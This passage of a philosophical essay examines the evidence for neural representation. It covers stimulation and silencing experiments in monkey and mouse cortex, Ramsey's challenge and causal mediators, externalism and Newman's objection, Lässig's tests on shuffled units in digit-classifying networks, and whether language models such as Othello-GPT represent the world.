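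The current made the monkeys report the preferred direction more often. In a fuller series published in 1992, it had a significant effect in 89 of 139 experiments, and in 86 of those 89 the shift was towards the preferred direction. Because the trials with current were chosen at random, a mere correlation between the cells' activity and the monkeys' reports cannot explain the result. The effect also depended on which cells the current reached. Chieko Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome reported in 1993 that much stronger currents, which probably spread to cells with other preferences, tended to make monkeys less accurate instead of shifting their reports in one direction.

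Newsome and Edmond Paré had tried the reverse in 1988 by injecting a toxin that kills cells in MT. Afterwards, the monkeys needed several times as many dots moving together to judge the direction, but they could judge the tilt of faint stationary stripes almost as well as before. The loss was therefore specific to motion, and much of the ability returned within weeks.

Liu D. Liu and Christopher Pack found in 2017 that temporarily silencing MT could severely impair a monkey's judgements of motion or barely affect them, depending on what the monkey had recently practised. MT presumably carried similar information about motion in both cases, so training seems to have changed which areas the rest of the brain relied on. This raises a problem for Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), who require a representation to have its causal role exclusively. On a strict reading of that requirement, MT would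 represent motion after one kind of practice but not after another.

### A decision signal that the decision may not need

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex, appears to be a place where monkeys make decisions. While a monkey watches moving dots, the firing of many LIP cells rises or falls as evidence accumulates, and this firing predicts the monkey's choice well. In 2006 Timothy Hanks, Jochen Ditterich and Michael Shadlen found that stimulating LIP changed how quickly monkeys reported the dots' direction, which suggested that the signal contributes to the decision.

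In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues recorded from LIP and MT in monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots, and then temporarily silenced each area with a drug. LIP activity correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices, and MT activity only weakly. Silencing MT badly impaired the judgements, while silencing LIP had no measurable effect on them, although the drug reached the groups of cells whose firing predicted the choices. The drug was working in LIP, because it changed which target the monkeys chose when they were free to look at either. The monkeys therefore did not seem to need LIP for this task, even though its activity predicted their choices better than MT activity did.

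When silencing an area causes no deficit, it can also mean that other areas have taken over. Danique Jeurissen and colleagues (2022) silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. The monkeys' decisions became clearly biased, but the bias faded within a session and more slowly across sessions, even though the cells remained silent. The monkeys probably used LIP before the researchers silenced it. Similarly, Piccinini and Thomson note that removing motor cortex sometimes causes no obvious problem with movement but impairs the learning of new movements.

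Silencing a signal tests whether the brain can manage without it, and stimulation tests whether the signal can affect behaviour. Neither directly tests whether the brain normally uses the signal, because the brain may compensate for losing a signal it was using, and stimulation may produce patterns that never occur naturally. Mace adds that interventions in the brain change several variables at once, so it may be unclear which one carries the content. The evidence that the brain uses signals in MT is strong because different methods agree. Stimulation shifts judgements in the predicted direction, and damage impairs the same kind of judgement.

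### Places, touch and colour

Experimenters have also made mice behave as if they were somewhere else. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues trained mice to run along a virtual corridor and lick for a reward in one zone. They identified each mouse's place cells with a microscope, then activated a small number of them with a laser. When they activated cells for the reward zone, the mice licked more even though they were outside the zone. When they activated cells for the start of the corridor, the mice behaved as if they were at the start.

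Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues used a less direct method in 2015. While a mouse slept, they stimulated a reward pathway in its brain whenever one chosen place cell fired. After waking, the mouse headed for the place where that cell normally fired, although it had received no reward there. It set off from places where the cell was probably silent, so a simple link from the cell's firing to a movement would not easily explain its behavior. The mouse seems instead to have learned that the place was good.

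Recent experiments on people allow finer control and better reports. In 2025 Giacomo Valle and colleagues stimulated the touch area of the cortex in people with paralysis, using implanted electrodes that each produced a sensation at a particular spot on the hand. When the researchers simultaneously activated several electrodes whose spots formed a line, participants felt an edge without prompting. Activating electrodes in sequence made them feel something move across the skin, and the researchers could control its direction and speed.

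Also in 2025, James Fong and colleagues used a laser to stimulate almost exclusively one type of cone in five people's eyes. No ordinary light can do this, because the cone types' sensitivities overlap. The participants saw a blue-green more saturated than any natural colour. When the experimenters shifted the laser by a few thousandths of a millimetre, so it missed the intended cones, the participants saw the laser's ordinary green. The visual system evidently uses the comparison between cone types, even for a pattern of cone activity it can never have received before.

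Showing that the brain uses a signal does not show what the signal stands for. Silencing parietal cells that respond to the number of things in view stopped monkeys responding to number, so the monkeys need these cells for that task. But in brain scans of people, the number that a patch of parietal cortex responded to most strongly changed with the size of the items. Pohl and colleagues think the area may represent a mixture of number and size, and number alone only when the task requires it.

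### The firing pin

Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, argues that showing that a signal both correlates with a stimulus and affects behaviour is not enough to establish representation. The best-known reason comes from William Ramsey's book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). In what he calls the job description challenge, Ramsey asks anyone who calls a state a representation to say what it does, as a representation, that other causes do not.

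Ramsey thinks that neuroscientists often rely on what he calls the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. On this notion, the firing pin of a gun would represent whether someone has pulled the trigger. The pin also passes tests of use, since its movement carries information about little besides the trigger, and pushing the pin by hand fires the gun. It would score well on all four of Pohl and colleagues' dimensions, even though it is only a switch. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, explains that Ramsey keeps the word "representation" for the structured kind that computational theories of mind assume, and regards the other kinds as more like receptors or causal mediators.

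*Representation Re-construed* defends neuroscientists by adding a condition to the receptor notion. According to the paper, neuroscientists attribute representations only to things they see as organisms, with goals, behaviour that serves those goals, and mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Few people see a gun that way. People are more willing to see Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting drinks cans, as an organism, and more willing still to see a frog as one. The frog's goals also explain why people describe its cells as detecting flies and not pellets.

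This is a plausible account of how scientists use the word "representation". It is weaker as an answer to Ramsey, because organisms can contain switches too. The sensory cell in the stretch reflex meets the new condition, but a spring would do much the same job. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa would allow scientists to call such detectors representations for now, because nobody yet knows which properties will matter in explaining cognition. That is sensible advice about vocabulary, but it doesn't yet answer Ramsey's question.

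### Causal mediators

John Krakauer and Ramsey applied this criticism to an earlier version of the four-dimension framework, which Pohl, Walker and colleagues set out in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (2024). Sprevak and Fallon report that Krakauer and Ramsey argue we can explain and predict just as much by treating neural states as causal mediators, or links in a chain between stimulus and response. In Salzman's experiment, moving dots normally excite certain MT cells, and those cells make the monkey look at a certain light. The current excites the same cells, so the monkey looks at the same light. This explains the result without mentioning what the cells represent.

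Krakauer and Ramsey would require stronger evidence, such as a demonstration of how higher-level computations "consume" the state. They still accept some forms of representation. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a preprint that makes the same criticism of Pohl and colleagues, accepts cognitive representations at higher levels of analysis but finds no compelling evidence for representations in neurons. In a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), the philosopher Rosa Cao also warned against confusing the neural and mental senses of "representation".

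*Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) gives one reason to keep the language of representation. When a face makes a cell in the fusiform face area fire, the light from the face, the retina and several visual areas are also causes of the firing, yet neuroscientists describe the cell's activity in terms of the face. Calling the activity a representation of the face gives them a convenient justification for this focus, which a list of the intermediate causes does not. Krakauer and Ramsey could reply that researchers are free to concentrate on whichever cause interests them. But they would have to explain why the face is so often the cause worth concentrating on, and the explanation would probably refer to what the animal does in response to faces.

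Another defence, from The Transmitter's article on Newtonian causation, is that a neuron can respond in the same way to input patterns that differ in detail, so the details are often irrelevant to the effect. The article infers that the effect depends on the patterns' meaning as well as their physical vehicles. But a vending machine also accepts both worn and shiny coins. Insensitivity to detail shows that a general description is the right one, and a mediator can have a general description too.

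### Observed, posited or inferred

Piccinini and Thomson think experiments have settled the dispute over neural representations, as better stains and microscopes settled the nineteenth-century argument over whether nerve fibres formed one continuous network or separate cells. In their view, to count as a representation, a sensory signal must carry information about something outside the system, similar signals must correspond to similar outside states, and the system must use the signals to guide behaviour. Motor signals must correspond in the same way to future states of the body or its surroundings, and must cause the movements that bring those states about. For example, a command to pick up an orange succeeds only if the person picks it up.

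The tuning of MT cells and Salzman's stimulation results together seem to meet all the sensory conditions. The firing pin does not clearly meet the condition about similar signals, because it has only two positions that matter. A thermostat's metal strip does meet it, because it bends gradually. Piccinini and Thomson add that the system must have the function of producing such signals, but a thermostat has that function too, through its designer. They accept that their account does not say what is distinctive about mental representations.

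Some signals outlast the stimulus. Suppose a monkey sees a light flash in one of eight equally likely positions, waits a few seconds, and then always looks at the right place. The eye movement carries 3 bits about where the light was. Since information cannot increase along a causal chain, some state inside the monkey must have carried at least 3 bits during the wait. In 1989 Shintaro Funahashi and colleagues found prefrontal cells that kept firing during such a wait, each for particular positions. Because the light was already gone, these cells could not just have been relaying current input from it. In later experiments, damage to this area made monkeys worse at looking towards certain remembered positions, though they could still look at visible lights there. Lasting activity is not enough by itself, since a light switch also stays on after the finger has gone.

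Drayson objects to the claim that anyone has observed these representations. An electrode measures changes in voltage, so a physiologist can perhaps observe neural activity. To call the activity a representation, the physiologist has to check it against conditions such as Piccinini and Thomson's, which are a theory of representation. The physiologist therefore infers the representation rather than observing it, as someone who sees puddles infers that it has rained.

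Manipulation might provide a more direct argument that neural representations are real. The philosopher Ian Hacking held that electrons are real because physicists can spray them at a metal ball to change its charge, whether or not any particular theory of electrons is true. Bence Nanay argues similarly for the representations that guide movement, citing experiments in which people adjust their reach or grip. Drayson points out that the experimenters changed the objects people reached for, not their brains. Salzman's current is a better parallel because it acts on the cells themselves. But someone who rejects representations can accept all the current's effects and still deny that the cells represent motion. Physicists can identify electrons by their effects, but identifying what a cell represents also requires a theory of content.

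Drayson concludes that representations are theoretical posits, which the experiments support to the extent that they support theories that mention representations. That seems right, and representations are not unusual in this respect. Aizawa notes in *Evidence for Representation* that scientists infer even a firing rate from what a measuring device shows, rather than simply observing it. He describes this reasoning as abduction, in which one infers a hypothesis because it explains the evidence, and argues that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley relied on it in their Nobel-winning research on the nerve impulse. He distinguishes abduction from inference to the best explanation, which would also need a rule for choosing between rival hypotheses.

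The behaviourist B. F. Skinner complained in 1957 that psychologists invent whatever inner ideas they need to explain behaviour. Aizawa replies that the inferences need not rest on behaviour alone. In 1948 Edward Tolman inferred from how rats ran mazes that they had cognitive maps, and O'Keefe and Dostrovsky later found place cells. Aizawa admits that nobody has yet explained exactly how the behavioural and neural evidence support each other. His account also leaves Krakauer and Ramsey's challenge open, because causal mediators explain the evidence too, and abduction as he defines it gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

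### One signal, several uses

To tell whether a signal is a representation or only a switch, one needs cases in which the two predict different things. A switch has a fixed effect on whatever it controls, while the effect of a representation should depend on what the animal is doing and change in the way its content predicts. For commands, Zina Ward suggests, as Sprevak and Fallon report, that a state directing action is a representation, and not just a trigger, if it brings about its outcome in a way that isn't tied to one specific behaviour. Cao proposes, as Drayson describes it, that a neural state can serve as a representation to the degree that changes in it match changes in the content that the behaviour reflects. Valle's electrode results come close to this, since changing the order in which the electrodes were active changed the direction of motion that people felt.

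In 2014, Christopher Fetsch and colleagues showed that monkeys can use one signal both to judge motion and to gauge their confidence in that judgment. They electrically stimulated motion-sensitive cortex while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and sometimes let the monkeys take a small, certain reward instead of answering. The current altered the monkeys' confidence much as a real change in the dots' motion would have. A current that adds to the evidence for rightward motion should make a monkey surer when the dots move right, and less sure when they move weakly left. It can therefore make the monkey less likely to take the safe reward in the first case and more likely in the second. We would expect this if the signal represents more rightward motion, but not if it only triggers a look to the right.

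A sceptic can still describe the cells as a mediator with two outputs, like a voltage that drives both a motor and a warning light. But the sceptic has to add another output for every new use, while the description in terms of content predicts the new use. A stronger test would therefore change the rule of the task. Suppose that someone sees two patches of dots in turn and says whether they moved the same way, and that a current favouring rightward motion accompanies the second patch. The current should make "same" more likely if the first patch moved right, and "different" more likely if it moved left. Such experiments are feasible, since in 2001 James Bisley and colleagues stimulated MT in monkeys that were comparing two directions across a delay, and altered their performance.

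Monkeys need long training for each rule, which gives their brains time to build a separate switch for it. People with implanted electrodes can learn a new rule from a single sentence. If the current had the effect expected from its supposed content within the first few trials under the new rule, it would be hard to defend calling it a mere trigger. If it pushed the person towards the same button under every rule, Ramsey's description would be right.

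*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers a framework that could make precise what it means to "consume" a state. It uses the theory of causal abstraction to say when a system carries out a given computation over suitable vehicles, and draws on research into artificial networks. Interventions on the physical system should have the results that the computation implies. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and an experimenter suspects that a certain group of units holds the sum of the first two. The experimenter records the group's state while the network adds 6, 1 and 8, then puts that state into the group while the network adds 2, 3 and 4. If the suspicion is right, the network should answer 11 (7 + 4) instead of its usual 9.

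To run the same test on a brain, an experimenter would record a pattern of activity while an animal does one thing and recreate it while the animal does another. Robinson did roughly this with a laser and a few place cells. The experimenter would have to fix the mapping between patterns and contents beforehand, because a sufficiently contrived mapping can fit almost any result. Nobody has yet recreated a whole pattern of activity in an animal accurately enough to rule out the possibility that some other feature of the activity caused the result.

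## Whether a network's internal relations alone can decide what it represents

Recreating a pattern of brain activity in a new setting tests what the pattern represents only if the pattern has the same content there. Internalists expect it to, as long as the rest of the brain is the same, because they think what a person's mental states are about depends only on the person's intrinsic properties, which an exact physical copy would share. Externalists think it also depends on the person's surroundings and past.

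The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* illustrates externalism with mosquito bites. A surgeon could make a mark on the skin exactly like a mosquito bite, but it would not be one, because no mosquito made it. Whether someone has cancer, however, depends only on the state of their body, even if radiation caused it. Externalists think that having a certain content is like having a mosquito bite, and internalists think that it is like having cancer.

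### Twin Earth

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and seas is a compound he called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam held that "water" still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, so a visitor from Earth who pointed at XYZ and called it water would have been wrong. He concluded that meanings are not in the head. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended this from words to thoughts. On their view, a person on Earth believes that water quenches thirst, while that person's twin has a belief about XYZ, although their brains are the same (ignoring the water in them).

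Burge argued in 1979 that other people's use of words also helps determine what a person's thoughts are about. In his example, Jane thinks she has arthritis in her thigh. She is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints. Burge then imagines that Jane has the same body and the same inner history, but grows up where people use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that can affect the thigh. In that case her belief is true, and it is about a different disease.

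Tim Crane replied that Jane would behave in the same way in both communities, so she probably has the same concept in both and merely uses the wrong word for it in one. Paul Boghossian objected to externalism with the example of Dry Earth, where exact copies of us only imagine the clear liquid in their taps and lakes. Their word "water" has no substance to refer to, but they seem to be thinking about something, and Boghossian argued that externalists cannot plausibly say what it is. In 1987 Jerry Fodor proposed a compromise in which the twins' beliefs share a narrow content, a rule that gives H₂O as the subject of the belief on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. In a 2009 poll of analytic philosophers, 51 per cent accepted or leaned towards externalism and 20 per cent internalism.

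Theories that base content on information or biological function are externalist, since both depend on things outside the brain. Internalism is more attractive for experience, because many philosophers think that exact physical copies, such as Davidson and Swampman, would have the same experiences. On the view David Chalmers named narrow representationalism, experiences depend on what brain states represent, which in turn depends on the brain alone. Lässig starts from this view and suggests that each cell gets its content from its relations to the other cells.

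### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that people can know only the structure of the world beyond their perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in a review the next year that this would be almost no knowledge at all. Suppose that three cells form a chain, in which the first excites the second and the second excites the third. One can define a relation that holds from a teapot to the Moon and from the Moon to Paris, and between no other pair. The three objects then have the same structure as the three cells. Newman's theorem generalises this to any structure and any collection with enough members. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that Russell's view would therefore leave only the number of things to be discovered by observation.

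Newman's objection also applies to content. If cells represented whatever shared their structure, the three cells would represent the teapot, the Moon and Paris as much as anything else.

The usual reply is that an arbitrary list of pairs should not count as a relation. In *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, Bueno and Meier (2019) argue that scientists always say what their structures are about, such as particles, genes or markets, and which physical relations they have in mind, so whether a structure fits is no longer trivial. Bueno and Meier accept that this makes structuralism impure, because part of the description is not structural. A philosopher of science can reasonably accept this too, because scientists can say what they are studying, but an internalist about content cannot accept it as easily, because nobody inside the brain can specify which relations in the world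 count.

Drawing on Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a structural match grounds representation only if the system uses it. This requires that the system's own processing be sensitive to the structure and that the match help explain the system's success. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and someone could match their shades with a range of things in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might also happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its patterns, the asteroids have nothing to do with the frog's success in catching flies.

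*Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) applies a similar test to theories of experience. Researchers looking for the neural basis of an experience often choose the brain structure that best matches how similar people find different stimuli. The paper points out that the best match may be a structure the brain cannot use, in which case researchers should exclude it.

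An internalist can accept that the brain has to be sensitive to the structure, since this concerns only what happens inside the brain. But success in catching flies depends on flies outside it, so an internalist who wants to rule out the asteroids needs another reason, or has to settle for a weaker claim. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, describes a reading of Russell on which people know how things are related but not which things they are, and this knowledge is far from trivial. An internalist could similarly make the weaker claim that internal relations determine how the contents of an experience are related, for instance that orange is between red and yellow, and that there is nothing more to determine.

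### Identifying shuffled units

Lässig tested how much internal relations determine what artificial networks represent. He defines the ambiguity of a representation as the conditional entropy H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I given the representation R. If ten interpretations are equally likely, the ambiguity is 3.32 bits.

His networks classified images of handwritten digits. Each had 784 input units, one per pixel, two middle layers of 50 units each, and ten output units, one per digit. He made 1,000 untrained networks, 1,000 trained in the standard way, and 1,000 trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the middle units (here 20 per cent) at each training step so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. The two trained kinds classified digits almost equally well.

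Each output unit has 50 incoming weights, the strengths of its connections from the last middle layer. For each of the 45 pairs among the ten output units, Lässig calculated the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 if the two lists of weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. He then shuffled the units and asked whether the similarities were enough to tell which unit stood for which digit.

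Lässig averaged the similarities between output units in five networks whose units he had labelled to make a reference table. For each of ten other networks, he tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the output units and chose the one that brought the network's table closest to the reference. This correctly identified every unit in networks trained with dropout, 38 per cent of units in those with standard training and 12 per cent in untrained networks, where chance was 10 per cent. The correct order fitted much better than any other after dropout, but many wrong orders fitted almost as well after standard training. Lässig estimates that an accuracy of 38 per cent means the similarities remove at least 12 per cent of the 3.32 bits of uncertainty about which unit is which.

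A small example shows why the method can work. Suppose that units A and B have a similarity of 0.5, A and C of 0.3, and B and C of 0.1. If the reference similarities are 0.5 between the digits 4 and 9, 0.3 between 4 and 1, and 0.1 between 9 and 1, then A must be 4, B must be 9 and C must be 1. With only two units there is a single similarity, and swapping the units does not change it, so Lässig got 50 per cent right, which is chance, when he used two units from the dropout networks. As he added units, accuracy rose to ten times chance.

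He also trained an artificial network as a decoder on the tables of 800 networks and tested it on 200 others. It identified about 75 per cent of the units in networks trained with dropout and 25 per cent in those trained the standard way. It did much worse when he gave it only one unit's similarities to the other nine, without the similarities among those nine, so the whole pattern seems to matter. The matching method also worked well when the reference and test networks had middle layers of different sizes.

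In a second experiment, a decoder used the similarities among the input units' outgoing weights to estimate how far each unit's pixel was from the centre of the image. Its estimates explained 84 per cent of the variance in distance for networks with standard training and 70 per cent for those with dropout. Lässig does not know why dropout helped with the digits but not with the pixels.

### Where the labels come from

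The reference table comes from networks whose units Lässig had labelled, so the experiment may still depend on the outside key it was meant to do without. He considers a version of this objection, that his decoders are no different from programs that read the same string of bits as a picture or as music. He replies that his decoders detect a structure already in the networks, since they work on previously unseen networks.

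This is right about which order fits best, because someone can read a bit string with any program but cannot choose which order of the units brings a table closest to the reference. The labels, however, come from outside the network. If Lässig had swapped the labels 3 and 8 on his five reference networks, the match would have been just as exact, and he would have identified every 3 unit as an 8. The experiment is like breaking a code that replaces each letter of an English text with a symbol. The most common symbol probably stands for E, and the frequencies make one reading much better than the others, but only for someone who knows how often each letter occurs in English.

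Lässig concedes that he measured H(I|R,C) rather than H(I|R), where C is the context: the kind of network, the set of images and the question the decoder has to answer. He regards this as a practical limit. A decoder could identify from the output weights alone, with 99.8 per cent accuracy, whether a dropout network had learned digits or items of clothing, so a universal decoder trained on many kinds of network might also infer the context. But such a decoder would still depend on a key, and a larger one, because it would learn from networks that someone had labelled.

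The difficulty is clearer in a variation on the experiment where the pixels of every image are rearranged according to one fixed scheme, so that each 3 becomes a scatter of dots. Lässig's networks have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so if the starting weights were rearranged in the same way, training on the scattered images would produce exactly the same weights as before, attached to different pixels. The 45 similarities would also be the same, and matching would identify a 3 unit in a network that had never received an image of a 3.

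A defender of internal relations could answer that the scattered images keep the relations that matter, since the same groups of pixels are dark together. The decoder for input units would even recover each pixel's original distance from the centre. This is a good answer, but it limits the content to what a 3 and its scattered version have in common, which is less than the shape of a 3. This matches the kind of knowledge Lutz describes, which is of relations but not of the things related.

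Another difficulty is that if a unit gets its content from its relations to the others, most output units in the standard networks have ambiguous content, yet those networks classify digits as well as the dropout networks do. An externalist can say that both kinds of network have the same contents because they were trained on the same digits. Lässig concludes instead that ambiguity is largely independent of performance. This fits his aim of finding a condition for conscious experience rather than for success at a task, though he does not claim that any of his networks is conscious. He suggests applying the method to the visual cortex to see whether cells' activity is less ambiguous when a person consciously sees a stimulus.

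### Models that learn from text

Language models have made the dispute less abstract because many of them learn from text alone. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to a clever octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and the octopus listens until it can predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It can write sensibly about coconuts, but it cannot connect the word with the fruit.

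In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training on text can nevertheless be enough for a language model to represent things in the world. They do not claim that the models understand anything or have minds. On their view, which combines theories based on information and function, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning favoured it for doing so. Language models meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the text interacted with the world. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have said or written.

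The second condition is harder to meet, because a model first learns to predict the next word, and a prediction can be correct whether or not the text is true. Developers then usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. If the judges prefer the more accurate of two answers, training favours internal states that help the model give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states can have content of their own, even though the model has no eyes or body. Cameras and robot arms don't help unless training also favours states for carrying information about what the cameras record or the arms do.

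Williams explains what difference the further training makes. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people have not heard and still write "Warsaw". The answer "Warsaw" is a success for a model that has only learned to predict words, because it is still the most likely word, but a mistake for a model trained to give true answers.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict moves from written records of Othello games, without any information about the board or the rules. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that its internal activity encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they altered the activity so that a piece changed sides, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board.

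This is stronger evidence than a decoder alone could give, because the encoding affects what the model does. But the record of moves determines the position, so the activity could be about a board or about a pattern in the record. Real text is also much less regular than a game, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge. For ordinary language models, Williams proposes adjusting the internal activity to match either the facts or the habits of writers, and seeing which adjustment improves the predictions more. The two can differ, since writers may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital.

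Nina Poth and Annika Schuster doubt that "representation" means the same thing in AI as in the study of minds. Sprevak and Fallon report that Poth and Schuster think the AI concept differs in what it implies about content, the possibility of misrepresentation, and use. If so, an engineer's finding that a model "represents" a board does not show that it does so in a neuroscientist's sense. This is a fair warning about Othello-GPT, but it has less force against the argument from further training, which includes its own conditions for error and use. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) holds that any reference in language models is derivative, inherited from human practice through text. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that this reference is inherited, since people also inherit the word "uranium", and still deny that the model's states need someone to interpret them.

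### The same inside, with a different past

Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine a language model whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained model. Like Swampman, it has the right organisation but no history, and they hold that its states represent nothing. In a second case, a model trained only to predict text ends up, by luck, with the same values as one that people have also trained for accuracy. They would allow the model trained only on prediction just the contents that predicting text can provide.

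An internalist would say that all these models have the same contents, if they have any, and that the same is true of Davidson and Swampman. Fodor would say that two such systems can share a narrow content while their states refer to different things. Nanay does not base function on history, so he can also attribute contents to Swampman. This does not make him an internalist, because those contents would still depend on Swampman's surroundings.

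Testing the models' answers could not settle this, because identical models would respond identically to every prompt. Lässig's method would also give the same result for both. The theories differ over which answers are mistakes. If both models answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the trained one is wrong. On the historical view, the chance copy is neither right nor wrong, and its sentence gets a meaning only from its readers, as might words that ants happened to trace in sand.

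The historical view has the odder consequence that a network's states could come to be about the world with almost no internal change. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even a little further training would begin to give the chance copy's states content, but if the copy already gave the answers its trainers preferred, that training might hardly change it. An internalist will take this as a reason to reject the view. An externalist can reply, as with Swampman, that without a history the match with the world is only luck.

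Someone could actually build the network trained on scattered images. It would have the same weights as an ordinary digit network, but its inputs would be connected to different pixels. An internalist who considers only the weights would say that the two networks represent the same things, while an externalist would say that one represents digits and the other scattered dots. If the digit network were given scattered images without its inputs being reconnected, it would misclassify most of them. Even the internalist has to mention something outside the network, such as the images it was supposed to classify, to call these answers errors.
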